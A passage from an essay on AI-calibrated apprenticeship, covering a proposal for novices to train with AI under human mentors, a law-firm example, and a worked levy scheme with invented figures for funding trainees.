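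### Apprenticeships with AI in them

In *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, Rousse and Scapini (2026) propose rebuilding apprenticeship partly around AI, which they call AI-calibrated apprenticeship. Novices would use AI under the guidance of human mentors, so that they build judgement from experience instead of bypassing it. Rousse and Scapini also want training to cultivate care, responsibility and the ability to make and keep commitments to other people, which they see as running counter to AI's tendencies. They describe their proposal as exploratory.

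In a law firm, a trainee might draft a clause alone and then ask an AI system to criticise it. A solicitor would go through the points where the trainee and the AI disagreed and explain which was right. The trainee would practise both drafting and judging AI.

Bastani and colleagues' results with a tutor that gives hints offer some support for this kind of training. But nobody has followed trainees for the years it takes to become an expert.

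The solicitor's time is also expensive, and the trainee's routine work used to help pay for it. A profession could share the cost by charging every employer a levy and giving the money to those that train. In the invented example, filling the 800 lost places each year would mean 8,000 extra trainees at a time. At £20,000 a year each, they would cost £160 million a year, or £1,600 for each of the 100,000 experts. An employer that trained nobody would still pay the levy, so it would save less by leaving the training to others.
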